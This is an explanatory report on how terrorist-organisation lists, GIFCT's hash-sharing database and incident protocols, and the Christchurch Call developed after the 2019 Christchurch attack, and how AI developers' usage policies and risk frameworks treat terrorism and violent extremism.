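# Terrorist-organisation lists and violent-extremism rules applied to generative AI

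## The Christchurch attack and the removal system built after it

Internet companies keep lists of terrorist and other violent organisations and use them to decide which posts to take down and which accounts to close. They also share a database that helps one company recognise a file another has already judged terrorist material, and governments have backed the arrangement with voluntary pledges. Much of this system took its present shape after March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. The system targets terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC). The term covers material that promotes, instructs in or glorifies terrorism or ideologically motivated violence, although the bodies involved define it differently.

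The companies that built the system were hosts, which store what users upload and show it to other people, as Facebook, YouTube and Dropbox do. Generators, such as chatbots and image models, compose new text, images, sound or video on request. Some developers of generators now take part in the hosts' system or have written related rules of their own, but people disagree about whether a list of organisations is much use in a product that writes propaganda instead of storing it. Much of the disagreement depends on how the lists and file-matching work on a host, and on what their designers were trying to stop, which in 2019 was a video of the attack.

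### The broadcast and its copies

The attacker killed 51 people and left another 40 with gunshot injuries at Masjid an-Nur and the Linwood Islamic Centre on 15 March 2019, according to New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack. The Commission reported that at 1.26 pm he updated his Facebook status with links to seven file-sharing websites that held copies of his manifesto. Two minutes later he posted anonymously on 8chan, a discussion board known for attracting people with white supremacist and anti-immigrant views, and directed its readers to his Facebook page. The Commission concluded that he intended the post to enlist an online community in spreading the manifesto and the video he was about to stream from a GoPro camera, and that it had that effect.

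A few days after the attack, Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice-president, reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. No viewer reported it during the broadcast. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended, so the stream lasted about 17 minutes. At the time, Facebook prioritised reports about broadcasts that had just ended only if they were reports of suicide, and this viewer had chosen a different reason. The company removed the video within minutes of a call from the New Zealand police.

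Facebook's automatic detection had also missed the livestream. Rosen explained that a detection system learns from many thousands of examples, and that footage of this kind was rare. Livestreamed video games can also look much like a real shooting, and a system that flagged thousands of them would have made the real broadcast hard to find.

Before anyone alerted Facebook, an 8chan user posted a link to a copy of the video on a file-sharing site, and Rosen's team believed that the wider circulation started there. Many later copies showed the same browser bookmarks bar as that screen recording. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they appeared. Roughly four in five of the copies it found therefore never reached a viewer, but the number it missed is unknown.

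Facebook failed to block the 300,000 copies even though its matching technology already worked well against the propaganda of terrorist organisations. Rosen attributed the failure to the number of versions in circulation, more than 800 of them visibly different. Some came from a core of people who kept editing the video to defeat detection. Many came from people with no such aim, who filmed a television with a phone, recorded their own screens, or cut the footage for a website. News channels also broadcast parts of it. Rosen pointed out that official ISIS propaganda, by contrast, reaches a committed set of followers, and mainstream media do not rebroadcast it. Facebook's engineers resorted to matching the soundtrack, which often remained recognisable when the picture had changed too much.

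Facebook also set two precedents that week. It designated the shootings as terror attacks, which brought any praise, support or representation of them under an existing ban, and it prohibited the video even as a segment in a news report. In *Update on New Zealand*, Sonderby (2019) reported for Facebook's legal department that the company had shared more than 800 visually distinct videos with other firms through a common database, along with web addresses and notes on how it was enforcing its rules.

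### What the Christchurch Call asked for

Two months later, on 15 May 2019, the European Commission joined 17 governments and eight companies in adopting the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge to rid the internet of terrorist and violent extremist material. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call* also reported that civil society groups were uneasy about the process. Another 31 countries, UNESCO and the Council of Europe joined that September. McCulloch's news report on the September meeting, *Christchurch Call*, put the total at 48 countries.

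The Christchurch Call sets out commitments for governments, for companies, and for the two together. Governments promised to address the causes of extremism through education, media literacy and the fight against inequality, to enforce existing laws, to encourage ethical standards in news coverage of attacks, and to consider regulation consistent with a free and open internet. Companies made a longer and more concrete list of promises, which included measures to prevent the upload of terrorist and violent extremist content and to remove it immediately and permanently, clear published rules, and an appeals process for users who dispute a removal. They also promised specific precautions for livestreaming, regular public reporting, and a review of the algorithms that might lead people towards such material. Governments and companies together promised to help smaller platforms get access to shared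 databases and to develop a way of responding quickly after an attack, possibly through a common crisis protocol.

Each of these commitments appears alongside a reference to human rights. The signatories did not define terrorist or violent extremist content, so each decides for itself what counts. The commitments apply mainly to services that host content. The companies agreed to prevent upload and dissemination on "social media and similar content-sharing services". Production of the material comes up only once, where governments agree to enforce laws against producing or disseminating it. The companies made no commitments about production because in 2019 none of them sold a service that would write a manifesto on request.

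### The reshaping of GIFCT

The shared database that Facebook used in March 2019 belonged to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had set up the forum in 2017. According to the US broadcaster VOA, they did so under pressure from American and European governments after a run of deadly attacks. The immediate concern was ISIS's use of social media. At first, GIFCT was a consortium that did not exist separately from its members.

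That changed on 23 September 2019, when New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, led a meeting on the Christchurch Call at the United Nations. GIFCT (2019) announced there that it would become an independent organisation with an executive director and its own technology, counterterrorism and operations staff. CNN (2019) quoted the ambition to create "a civil defense style mechanism", modelled on the response to fires and floods. Microsoft (2019) called a new crisis protocol one of the day's most important announcements. Under the protocol, companies would prepare for violent incidents and alert one another when they happened. GIFCT has since registered as a non-profit in the United States.

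GIFCT is independent in the sense that it is a separate legal body with its own staff, but the industry still runs it. According to its *Governance* page, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube hold seats on the Operating Board as founders, and the other members elect up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch hold those seats in 2026, and Meta has the chair. Twitter, now X, is the only founder without a seat. A committee of people from civil society, government and intergovernmental organisations has advised the board without controlling it, and in November 2026 GIFCT's *News* page carried the announcement of a new Independent Advisory Council.

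GIFCT's membership has grown from the original four companies to 33 at the end of 2024 and, according to its annual review, *2025* (2025), to nearly 40 a year later. The seven that joined in 2025 include TikTok, Roblox, GitHub and the AI developer Anthropic. To join, a company must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, be able to receive and act on reports and appeals, publish regular transparency data and commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. It does not have to adopt anyone else's definition of terrorism or list of terrorist organisations.

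### An entity list at work: Meta's policy

An entity list is a list of organisations and people that a government, the UN or a company has formally named as terrorist or dangerous, so that staff and software can decide what to block. Meta has one of the most developed lists, and its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy explains how the company uses it on Facebook, Instagram and its other services.

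Meta's staff place each designated entity in one of two tiers. The first is for entities that the company considers most directly tied to offline harm. It includes every entity that the US government has designated as a Foreign Terrorist Organization or a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, as well as the drug traffickers on a separate US list. Meta also adds entities of its own choosing. It defines a terrorist entity as a non-state actor that engages in, advocates or substantially supports planned violence intended to coerce or influence a population, a government or an international organisation for a political, religious or ideological aim. The violence must cause or attempt death or serious injury to civilians or others not taking part in the fighting, or serious damage to property linked to such harm. Meta defines hate entities and criminal organisations separately.

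| | Who is in it | What Meta removes |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, including US-designated ones | Glorification, all forms of support, representation, and references whose intent is unclear |
| Tier 2 | Armed groups that fight states or militaries without deliberately targeting civilians; groups that prepare or advocate future violence; repeat violators of the rules on hateful conduct | Glorification, material support and representation |

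Meta also designates events, including terrorist attacks and any attack that kills or seriously injures three or more people, and treats them much like Tier 1 entities. It bans footage of these events made by the attacker, regardless of why someone posts it. Meta designates four ideologies as well: Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism.

Users can still name an entity on the list. The list determines only whether the policy applies, and a reviewer or a classifier (a model that sorts content into allowed and disallowed categories) must then judge whether the post glorifies, supports or represents the entity. Glorification means defending the entity's violence as justified, celebrating it as an achievement, or expressing a wish to join. Meta gives "Hitler did nothing wrong" as an example. Support includes money, material aid and recruitment, which Meta groups as material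 support, as well as passing on an entity's official communications or issuing a call to action on its behalf. Representation means claiming to be a member or running a page in the entity's name.

The policy's exceptions allow people to report news about a designated entity, discuss it neutrally, condemn it or satirise it. Neutral discussion includes comparing the threats from al-Qaeda and ISIS, or remarking that one mass murderer's life shows how complicated radicalisation can be. Users may also discuss the human rights of designated people and peacefully advocate a political outcome that a designated group also wants.

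Meta expects users to make their purpose clear and removes posts by default when the intention is ambiguous. Its policy rationale states this rule in general terms, and the detailed provisions spell it out for Tier 1 entities and designated events. Meta can remove unclear jokes and uncaptioned positive references for this reason. It also treats a direct quotation from a designated organisation as support if no caption shows that the post is news, discussion or criticism. A researcher who uploads an excerpt from an ISIS statement without such a caption therefore breaks the same rule as a propagandist who posts the same excerpt. On a hosting platform, a moderator can usually look for a caption that distinguishes the two, and can also check the account's name and earlier posts.

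Meta discloses less about how an organisation gets onto the list. *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, which the company updated on 1 October 2026, describes an internal process that draws on many sources and takes no account of region or ideology. Under rules Meta announced in January 2024, an entity can be removed if it meets three conditions: it is not on the relevant US government lists, it is no longer involved in violence or hate, and it does not serve as a symbol of violence or hate or as material for inciting more. The first condition qualifies Meta's claim to ignore region, because a US designation puts a group in Tier 1 and keeps it there, whatever Meta's own analysts think of the group.

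Meta does not publish the full list. It cites security and legal risks and says the groups would likely use the information to evade enforcement. A company representative also told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that publishing the list could put employees' safety at risk. The American designations are public, so outsiders can reconstruct that part of the list, but they cannot see which groups Meta has added on its own judgement. A user therefore cannot check beforehand whether a local militia or party is among those additions.

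### How companies share fingerprints of known material

Moderators can use a list to see which organisations matter, but they need another tool to recognise, among millions of uploads, a video that another company has already removed. GIFCT members use hashes for this. A hash is a short string of numbers that software computes from a file, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. GIFCT supports two types. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because any change to the file produces an entirely different hash. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits an image or video, so software can search for close matches as well as identical ones. Perceptual hashes can withstand only limited alteration, as was already clear from the 800 versions of the Christchurch video, and this limit matters a great deal for newly generated material.

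The process starts when a member company's moderators or software find a video that breaks the company's own rules and appears to fit GIFCT's criteria. The company computes the video's hash on its own systems and submits it to the hash-sharing database with labels for the type of file, any associated terrorist entity, and what the content does, such as glorify an attack or recruit. GIFCT does not receive the video or any information about the person who posted it.

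Other members regularly query the database and compare its hashes with the files on their own services. A match triggers no automatic action. In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT stressed that each member decides for itself what to do, according to its own policies. One company may delete the file, and another may send it to a reviewer or leave it up because it appears in a news report. A member that disagrees with a label, or thinks the content doesn't belong in the database, can record that view for the others to see. The company that submitted a hash can withdraw it.

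Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access to GIFCT's database. At the end of 2024, GIFCT named 24 services that had connected to it or were connecting, including YouTube, X, Dropbox, Zoom and the link-shortening service Bitly. It said they dealt mainly with user-generated content. All 24 were services to which people bring existing files or links.

According to the annual report, the database then held about 2.3 million hashes, which corresponded to some 408,000 distinct items, 38,000 more than a year before. About 330,000 of the items were images, 78,000 were videos, and some 200 were text, all related to PDFs. There were between five and six hashes per item, presumably because the database included altered copies and some files were hashed by more than one method. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), a summary of the following year's report, covers new members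 and incidents but gives no later count of hashes.

About 91% of the hashes carried a behavioural label, which records the type of terrorist or violent extremist conduct in the content. Of these, 76% were labelled for glorifying terrorist acts, 17% for graphic violence connected with an attack, and 2% for imminent, credible threats. Recruitment and instruction together made up 5%, so little of the labelled material invites people to join an attack or tells them how to carry one out.

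Other members had commented on only about 2% of the hashes, and the great majority of those comments expressed agreement. This is weak evidence that the labels are right, because members choose which hashes to comment on. GIFCT has been looking into what keeps them from giving more feedback. Labels also become harder to check over time, because companies delete removed content when their retention periods expire. A hash cannot be turned back into a picture, so nobody can then check whether the label was fair. Members sometimes withdraw hashes for this reason.

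### From the UN list to behavioural criteria

The rules for what members may add to the database have changed several times, moving away from a fixed list of names. At first, members could share images and videos only if they came from an entity on the UN Security Council's sanctions list under Resolution 1267, which covers al-Qaeda and ISIS. American companies with different definitions of terrorism could all accept a list backed by the Security Council. But the list did not cover white supremacist violence, and the Christchurch attacker was not on any such list.

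GIFCT made its first extension in 2019, to content that attackers produce when they livestream or record their violence. This content qualifies if the attack triggered GIFCT's incident procedure, regardless of who the attacker was or whether any organisation was behind the attack.

A second round of extensions followed a 2021 GIFCT report on recommendations from outside experts and its own members. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) set out the resulting criteria, which opened the database to attackers' manifestos and branded terrorist publications, including some neo-Nazi and white supremacist ones identified with specialists' help. As GIFCT noted, attackers are rarely formal members of a known terrorist organisation, yet sympathisers share their manifestos for years. The criteria also admitted hashes of web addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, a separate body, through its Terrorist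 Content Analytics Platform. That platform also works from lists, covering ISIS, al-Qaeda and their affiliates, and far-right groups designated by one of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). GIFCT has said that it also made these extensions to correct a bias towards Islamist extremism in the wider counterterrorism field.

To govern material from outside the UN list, the 2022 document introduced what GIFCT calls behavioural inclusion parameters. Content has to meet all four of them:

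- its producer is not a government body, such as a national military;
- it carries a visible or textual mark of affiliation with a violent extremist organisation, movement or ideology, for instance a logo, slogan or code;
- the group or movement behind it holds hatred of people with a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, as a core tenet;
- the content itself advocates civilian or vigilante violence in order to further that hatred.

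GIFCT now describes its approach as behaviour-based, and it is more so than the original rule. However, three of the four parameters still concern who made the material or whom it claims to speak for, and only the last depends purely on what the content urges people to do. A text that called for murder but had no insignia and no identifiable movement behind it would fail the second parameter and probably the third. A hash can carry both an organisation's name and a behavioural label, so the 91% figure for behavioural labels reflects how members describe content and does not measure how much of it would have qualified under the old UN rule.

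The criteria are still under revision. Researchers from START, a US consortium that studies terrorism, led a working group on them in 2024. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT committed to carrying out the group's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025.

### Incident response

Christchurch also led to a lasting procedure for the first hours after an attack. GIFCT modelled its Content Incident Protocol on what its members had done in March 2019 and first used it that October, when a gunman livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. It later added two types of activation for events that did not fit the original protocol. By the end of 2024 it had activated the framework 21 times, and ten of those activations allowed members to share hashes of the attacker's own footage.

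On 23 August 2024, for example, a hostage-taking and murder took place in Volgograd, Russia, and the perpetrators' videos began to appear online. GIFCT identified reports of the content on members' services, contacted the platforms concerned, assessed the event against its criteria, activated the response and then alerted every member company (GIFCT, 2024). Members could then add hashes of the videos under a label specific to the incident. Under today's equivalent procedure, the Operating Board must approve activation, after which GIFCT informs the relevant governments as well as its members.

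About 13% of all hashes had incident labels at the end of 2024. The killing of one man in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounted for 40% of these. Christchurch accounted for 31%, which would be roughly 90,000 hashes. GIFCT attributes the continued additions to people who keep posting new versions to evade detection, and members were still storing variants of the Christchurch footage more than five years after the attack.

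In September 2025 the organisation replaced its three types of activation with new ones. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* defines them by what the attacker left online:

- a Perpetrator Content Incident, when the attacker or an accomplice produced footage or other content of the attack, which opens the database to hashes of it;
- a Digital Footprint Incident, when the attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack;
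- an Incident Advisory, for events where the information is very unclear or the end is not in sight.

Activations have become more frequent. The table in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 14 in 2025 and 21 in 2026 up to 2 October, and GIFCT announced three more later that month, in South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. Ten of the 2026 activations were Perpetrator Content Incidents. The older procedures for sharing footage took from the Halle attack to the end of 2024 to reach the number recorded in these ten months. Some of the increase may come from the new definitions and from a larger organisation noticing more incidents, so the figures are an imperfect measure of how often attackers film themselves.

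During the review that led to the new framework, GIFCT recorded widespread concern that AI-generated content around terrorist attacks might increase. The three types are nevertheless based on a real event and what its perpetrator put online. A fabricated video of an attack, made by an admirer who took no part in it, does not appear to meet the definition of a Perpetrator Content Incident, though GIFCT could still issue an advisory about the event and warn its members that fakes were circulating.

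## What AI developers have joined and what their rules say

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, joined the Christchurch Call at a summit in Paris on 10 November 2023. Governments and platforms had drafted the pledge with other businesses in mind, and neither company ran a social network or a video site at the time. Anthropic has since joined GIFCT, and both companies prohibit terrorist use of their models. But they have adopted few of the platforms' methods for enforcing such rules. Anthropic's usage policy cites no list of organisations, and GIFCT does not name either company among the users of its hash-sharing database.

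### The Paris summit

Discord and the video service Vimeo joined the Call on the same day. *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) also reports seven new specialist partner organisations and 11 additions to the Call's advisory network. Meta, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models and run platforms, were already members, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms rally behind Ardern’s Christchurch Call to fight extremist content online*. But Meta and Google sent nobody to Paris, and Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore".

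The governments and companies at the summit declared that terrorists and violent extremists would inevitably weaponise advanced AI if there were no safeguards, in a statement quoted in Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*. Members pledged to help identify and counter terrorist abuse of AI and announced US$1.3 million in new funding and technical support for a research network.

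The summit also covered the use of AI for moderation. Tech Against Terrorism's *Christchurch Call Leaders’ Summit 2023* (2023) described the organisation's partnership with Microsoft, which the leaders welcomed in their joint statement. Tech Against Terrorism would give Microsoft's researchers secure access to its collection of terrorist material so they could train Azure AI Content Safety, a moderation product, to recognise such content. The product's customers could then screen text and images that were not in any hash database.

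People at the summit disagreed about how urgent the misuse of generators was. According to Axios, Tech Against Terrorism estimated that people were creating around 5,000 pieces of AI-generated terrorist content a week. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, said that Hamas and Hezbollah were trying out image generators, but that he worried more about an older problem, the some 300 websites where ISIS, al-Qaeda and others distributed material without interference. He also told the leaders that governments and companies had taken days or weeks to respond to the content that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October.

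Ardern, by then the former prime minister, praised the AI companies for their openness. She contrasted it with the record of social media, which she described as "harm first, retrofit solutions later". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that his company had "a lot to learn" about suppressing terrorist content. He said its most important safety strategy was iterative deployment, which means releasing the technology and improving it as it goes. This approach differs less from social media's record than Ardern implied, because a company that learns from deployment also discovers some harms after release.

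### What joining the Call requires

Some of the 2019 company commitments suit a chatbot better than others. An AI developer can publish clear rules and let users appeal suspensions, much as a platform can. It can also screen the files users attach to prompts, which is roughly equivalent to preventing upload. The livestreaming precautions have no obvious application to a chatbot, since it doesn't broadcast anything.

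No one checks very closely what members have done, either. The Call includes a pledge of regular public reporting, but Axios found that members had virtually no reporting requirements in practice. A progress report on the Call covered only two companies, Google and Microsoft. Axios also noted that a company could cut its moderation staff and still take credit for signing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's membership is therefore evidence that they accept the aim of eliminating terrorist content, but weak evidence of what they do about it.

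To join the Call, members must commit themselves to a free, open and secure internet and to human rights. Ardern acknowledged that this complicates membership in some cases. She said that non-democracies, and companies based in them, could apply the Call's standards without joining. A Chinese developer could do this, for example, but outsiders would then have no public commitment to hold it to.

### GIFCT members and the hash-sharing database

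Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025. Five of the forum's 39 members offered AI services at the end of that year, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The report does not identify the five, and its categories overlap because one company may run a social network, a search engine and a chatbot.

Three large AI developers, Meta, Microsoft and Google (through YouTube), helped found GIFCT several years before they released chatbots. OpenAI was not among the seven companies that joined in 2025. Heath (2026) wrote in *Closing the Gap* that nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies had become members. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, fits this description through its parent company.

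X, a founding member of GIFCT, ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X left to concentrate on its internal trust and safety work. X is also a main outlet for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so GIFCT lost a member that both hosts posts and offers users a generative AI tool.

GIFCT's entry requirements are modest for an AI developer. Besides meeting the conditions on public rules, appeals, transparency and human rights, a company must support civil society groups that challenge extremism and must want to explore new technical solutions, according to GIFCT's *Membership* page. It can meet the last requirement by explaining how it uses automated moderation or by expressing interest in the hash-sharing database, so it need not connect to the database. To meet the transparency requirement, a member must publish its numbers of takedowns "in general", but need not say how many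 concerned terrorism.

GIFCT named 23 services that had connected to the database or were connecting at the end of 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft were on the list, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. GIFCT introduced the names with the word "include", so the list may be incomplete. Google and Microsoft also store enormous numbers of files for their users, so their being listed does not establish that their chatbots check anything against the database.

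An AI developer connected to the database could use the hashes to check images and documents that users attach to prompts, or to remove known propaganda from training data. The database would help little with the text a chatbot writes, because it still covered only about 200 distinct texts at the end of 2025.

Anthropic may get more from GIFCT's other services. After GIFCT activates its incident response, it sends members bulletins on the attack and the ideology or movement behind it, with information for moderators and investigators when available. In 2025 it also translated slogans and slurs for members. A developer could use this material to recognise a new attacker's name or catchphrase in prompts within days, long before it trains another model. GIFCT also ran a working group on AI and published the group's findings in December 2025 (GIFCT, 2025).

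### Open-source tools and referrals to support

OpenAI also founded ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) with Google, Roblox and Discord. The non-profit, launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris, was originally intended for child safety and offers other companies free, open-source AI tools for finding, reviewing and reporting child sexual abuse material. The Christchurch Call then announced a partnership with ROOST to offer such tools for terrorist and violent extremist content.

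The partners want to give smaller online services moderation capacity they could not afford to build. They also plan to research ways to prevent uploads, detect and remove content immediately, and steer users away from it. All of this work concerns services that host content. OpenAI takes part as a technology provider, and the partnership puts no new restriction on what ChatGPT may write.

A second project, aimed at chatbot users, involves ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up that already works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a chatbot's safeguards flag a user as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine matches that person with a nearby human-run service from its network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. In April 2026, Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported that the company was in talks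 with the Christchurch Call about extending this work to violent extremism. The Call would give guidance, and ThroughLine would develop the tool.

ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, expected that a chatbot trained with experts' help would respond to people who showed signs of extremism, and that the service would also refer them to offline mental health support. He argued that when a chatbot ends a conversation because someone has disclosed a crisis, nobody else learns of it and the person may still be without help. Reuters also cited a 2025 study from New York University's Stern business school, which found that heavier moderation had moved sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

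This approach depends on a judgement about the user, unlike a list or a rule about content. A person can show violent extremist tendencies over many conversations without naming an organisation or asking for anything prohibited. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the idea good and necessary because relationships are part of the problem as well as content. He warned that its success would depend on the quality of the follow-up and of the services it sent people to.

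ThroughLine was still testing the technology and had set no release date, and Taylor had not decided whether the tool would alert the authorities to dangerous users. OpenAI confirmed only that it worked with ThroughLine, and Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to Reuters. An adviser to the Call hoped to offer the product to moderators of gaming forums and to parents and caregivers.

It was unsettled at the time whether AI developers should alert the authorities. In February 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that it had banned a user who later carried out a deadly school shooting in Canada, and that it had not told the authorities. The Canadian government threatened to intervene.

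### What the usage policies prohibit

The rules that developers write for their own customers are short compared with Meta's policy for its platforms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, deals with terrorism in a section on inciting violence or hateful behaviour. The section contains four prohibitions. Users may not:

- incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour;
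- provide material support for organisations or individuals associated with any of these;
- facilitate or promote violence or intimidation against people, animals or property;
- engage in or promote discrimination on the basis of a protected attribute.

The policy does not define terrorism or violent extremism, or explain how close a connection makes an organisation "associated" with either. It does not cite the American designations that put a group in Meta's first tier, or the UN list that GIFCT started with.

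Most of these prohibitions are output rules, which judge what a text or image does, such as recruiting or instructing, regardless of which organisation it names. A separate section on weapons, which bars users from designing or making explosives, is also an output rule. A user who asks for a bomb design breaks it whether or not the bomb is for a group such as ISIS. The material support clause is an entity rule, because a reviewer has to know who will benefit, but it has no list of entities.

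Unlike Meta's policy, the section has no written exceptions for news, neutral discussion, condemnation or satire. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic's hacking rules exempt authorised security research, its surveillance rules exempt journalism and content moderation, and its impersonation rules exempt clearly disclosed parody and fiction. A scholar who asks Claude to analyse an al-Qaeda statement therefore has to rely on the ordinary meaning of "promote" and "provide". Users can apply for adjusted safeguards through named programmes, but these cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, so they would not help this scholar. Some government customers can negotiate different restrictions by contract.

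Anthropic enforces the policy by monitoring use. It may warn a customer, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. Its real-time safeguards can also block an answer. Anthropic tells users that a block does not in itself mean they have broken the policy, so the scholar may lose an answer without having done anything prohibited. The company promises to report child sexual abuse to the relevant authorities but makes no similar promise in the extremism section.

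OpenAI and Google have comparable prohibitions. Heath described the terrorism provisions in their usage policies and Anthropic's as brief statements that forbid terrorist activity. He also found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined extremism in their recent models' system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards. He noted that Microsoft had dedicated processes for detecting and escalating violent extremist content and took part in GIFCT's incident responses.

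### From depicting support to providing it

Anthropic's material support clause used to prohibit a different act. The *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, told users not to "depict support" for organisations or individuals associated with violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. The description of those organisations and individuals has not changed.

Anthropic made the change between June 2024 and November 2026. A revision that took effect on 15 September 2025 could plausibly have included it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced that revision, explained new rules on cybersecurity and AI agents, a looser ban on political content, clearer language on law enforcement, and narrower requirements for high-risk uses. It presented these as some of the changes and did not mention the clause on extremist organisations.

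Anthropic's 2024 wording resembled a platform's speech rule, since it concerned what content shows. Read literally, it covered a short story whose narrator admires al-Qaeda, or a mock recruitment speech that a teacher wants pupils to analyse. It had none of the definitions, examples and exceptions that accompany Meta's rule on support.

In American criminal law, "material support" means providing services, money or other help to a foreign terrorist organisation that the government has designated. Under the new wording, the teacher's speech no longer breaks the policy merely by showing support. It would break the policy if it helped a real organisation, or if it promoted terrorism, which the first prohibition covers.

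The new clause also covers help that the old one missed. For example, a member of an armed group might ask a chatbot to organise the group's accounts, repair its website or plan deliveries. The resulting spreadsheet or code would be a service to the group, even though nothing in it expresses support for extremism. To enforce the rule, Anthropic would have to learn who the customer is or whom the work is for, and then decide whether that organisation is one the rule covers.

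American law defines material support to a foreign terrorist organisation by reference to a public list, so a lawyer can look up whether a group is on it. Anthropic uses the term without a list and applies it to anyone "associated with" terrorism, extremism or hateful behaviour, including domestic movements and individuals whom no government has designated. Customers have to guess how the company would classify a militia, a separatist party or a charity with links to either.

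Anthropic may not have intended to import a legal concept. It removed the word "depict" from other parts of the policy too. In 2024 it prohibited users from promoting, trivialising or depicting graphic violence, and it now prohibits promoting, trivialising or glorifying it. It has also dropped a 2024 ban on violent or gory content inspired by real acts of violence. These edits all permit more fiction and description while still prohibiting endorsement and practical help, which suggests that the new extremism clause is part of a general move away from restricting what a text portrays. Still, the term is so familiar from counterterrorism law that its choice is hard to attribute to chance, and readers with legal training will take it in its legal sense.

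### Terrorism in the frontier risk frameworks

The leading developers also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe which dangerous capabilities the companies look for in their most advanced models and how they will respond. Heath found that none of the three treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area. Extremism does appear in some of the companies' system cards.

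| | Usage policy | System cards Heath examined | Frontier risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibits terrorist use | Mythos 5 and Fable 5: extremism was a scenario for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output | No separate category for terrorism |
| OpenAI | Prohibits terrorist use | GPT-5.5: extremism was a category in tests of disallowed content | No separate category; mentions terrorists among those who might seek weapons of mass destruction |
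| Google | Prohibits terrorist use | Gemini 3.5 Flash: no similar language | No separate category for terrorism |

Microsoft has agreed with government institutes in Britain and the United States to test frontier models in areas such as criminal misuse, but Heath saw no sign that the agreements cover extremism as a distinct threat.

The frameworks omit terrorism as a category partly because they sort risks by what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, whereas terrorism is a matter of who acts and why. A group seeking a nerve agent is already covered under chemical weapons, whatever its cause. Propaganda, recruitment and the planning of a knife or vehicle attack have no such category, and developers deal with them mainly through usage policies and ordinary safeguards.

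How much this matters depends on how much AI helps terrorists, which researchers dispute. Heath thinks AI makes terrorist groups more effective and that their use of it for recruitment and planning is already a threat. He acknowledges that other scholars say terrorists' use of AI is improvised and experimental, and that the danger is overstated. Heath has a professional interest in the question because he runs a start-up that turns red-teaming results into governance advice, and he tests models as a consultant for OpenAI and Anthropic. His article appeared with the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which GIFCT funds. However, his finding about the frameworks' categories does not depend on his view of the threat, and anyone can check it against the published documents.

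Governments have mostly organised their work in the same way. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but has no separate category for terrorism. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse in general. A US bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require intelligence officials to report to Congress every year for six years but would impose no duties on developers. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism has published a voluntary guide on AI and violent extremism for practitioners.

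Heath wants developers and governments to run regular red-teaming on terrorism and to set up a dedicated channel for sharing intelligence about terrorists' use of AI. He suggests that GIFCT could host the channel. As well as exchanging hashes of finished files, members could then warn one another about jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and patterns of prompting that point to misuse.

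## The case for carrying entity lists into AI models

Heath's proposed channel would carry warnings about how terrorists misuse AI. It would not need a list of banned organisations, and he does not ask for one. The bodies that defend such lists were writing about platforms, so anyone who wants developers to use an entity list in a chatbot has to rely on arguments made for another kind of product. Some of those arguments apply to chatbots better than others.

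### Who defends lists

The fullest defence is Tech Against Terrorism's *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023), a study of how ten countries and two supranational bodies designate terrorist groups. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments, not companies, to decide what counts as terrorist content online, and it considers designation an underused way to do this.

The Counter Extremism Project (CEP), a non-profit that campaigns against extremists' financial networks, makes a narrower demand. In *Financing of Terrorism and Social Media Platforms*, Schindler (2020) called on companies to search their own services for people the UN Security Council has listed as terrorist financiers. Schindler, a senior director at CEP, used to coordinate the UN team that monitors ISIS, al-Qaeda and the Taliban, so he has a professional attachment to the list he recommends.

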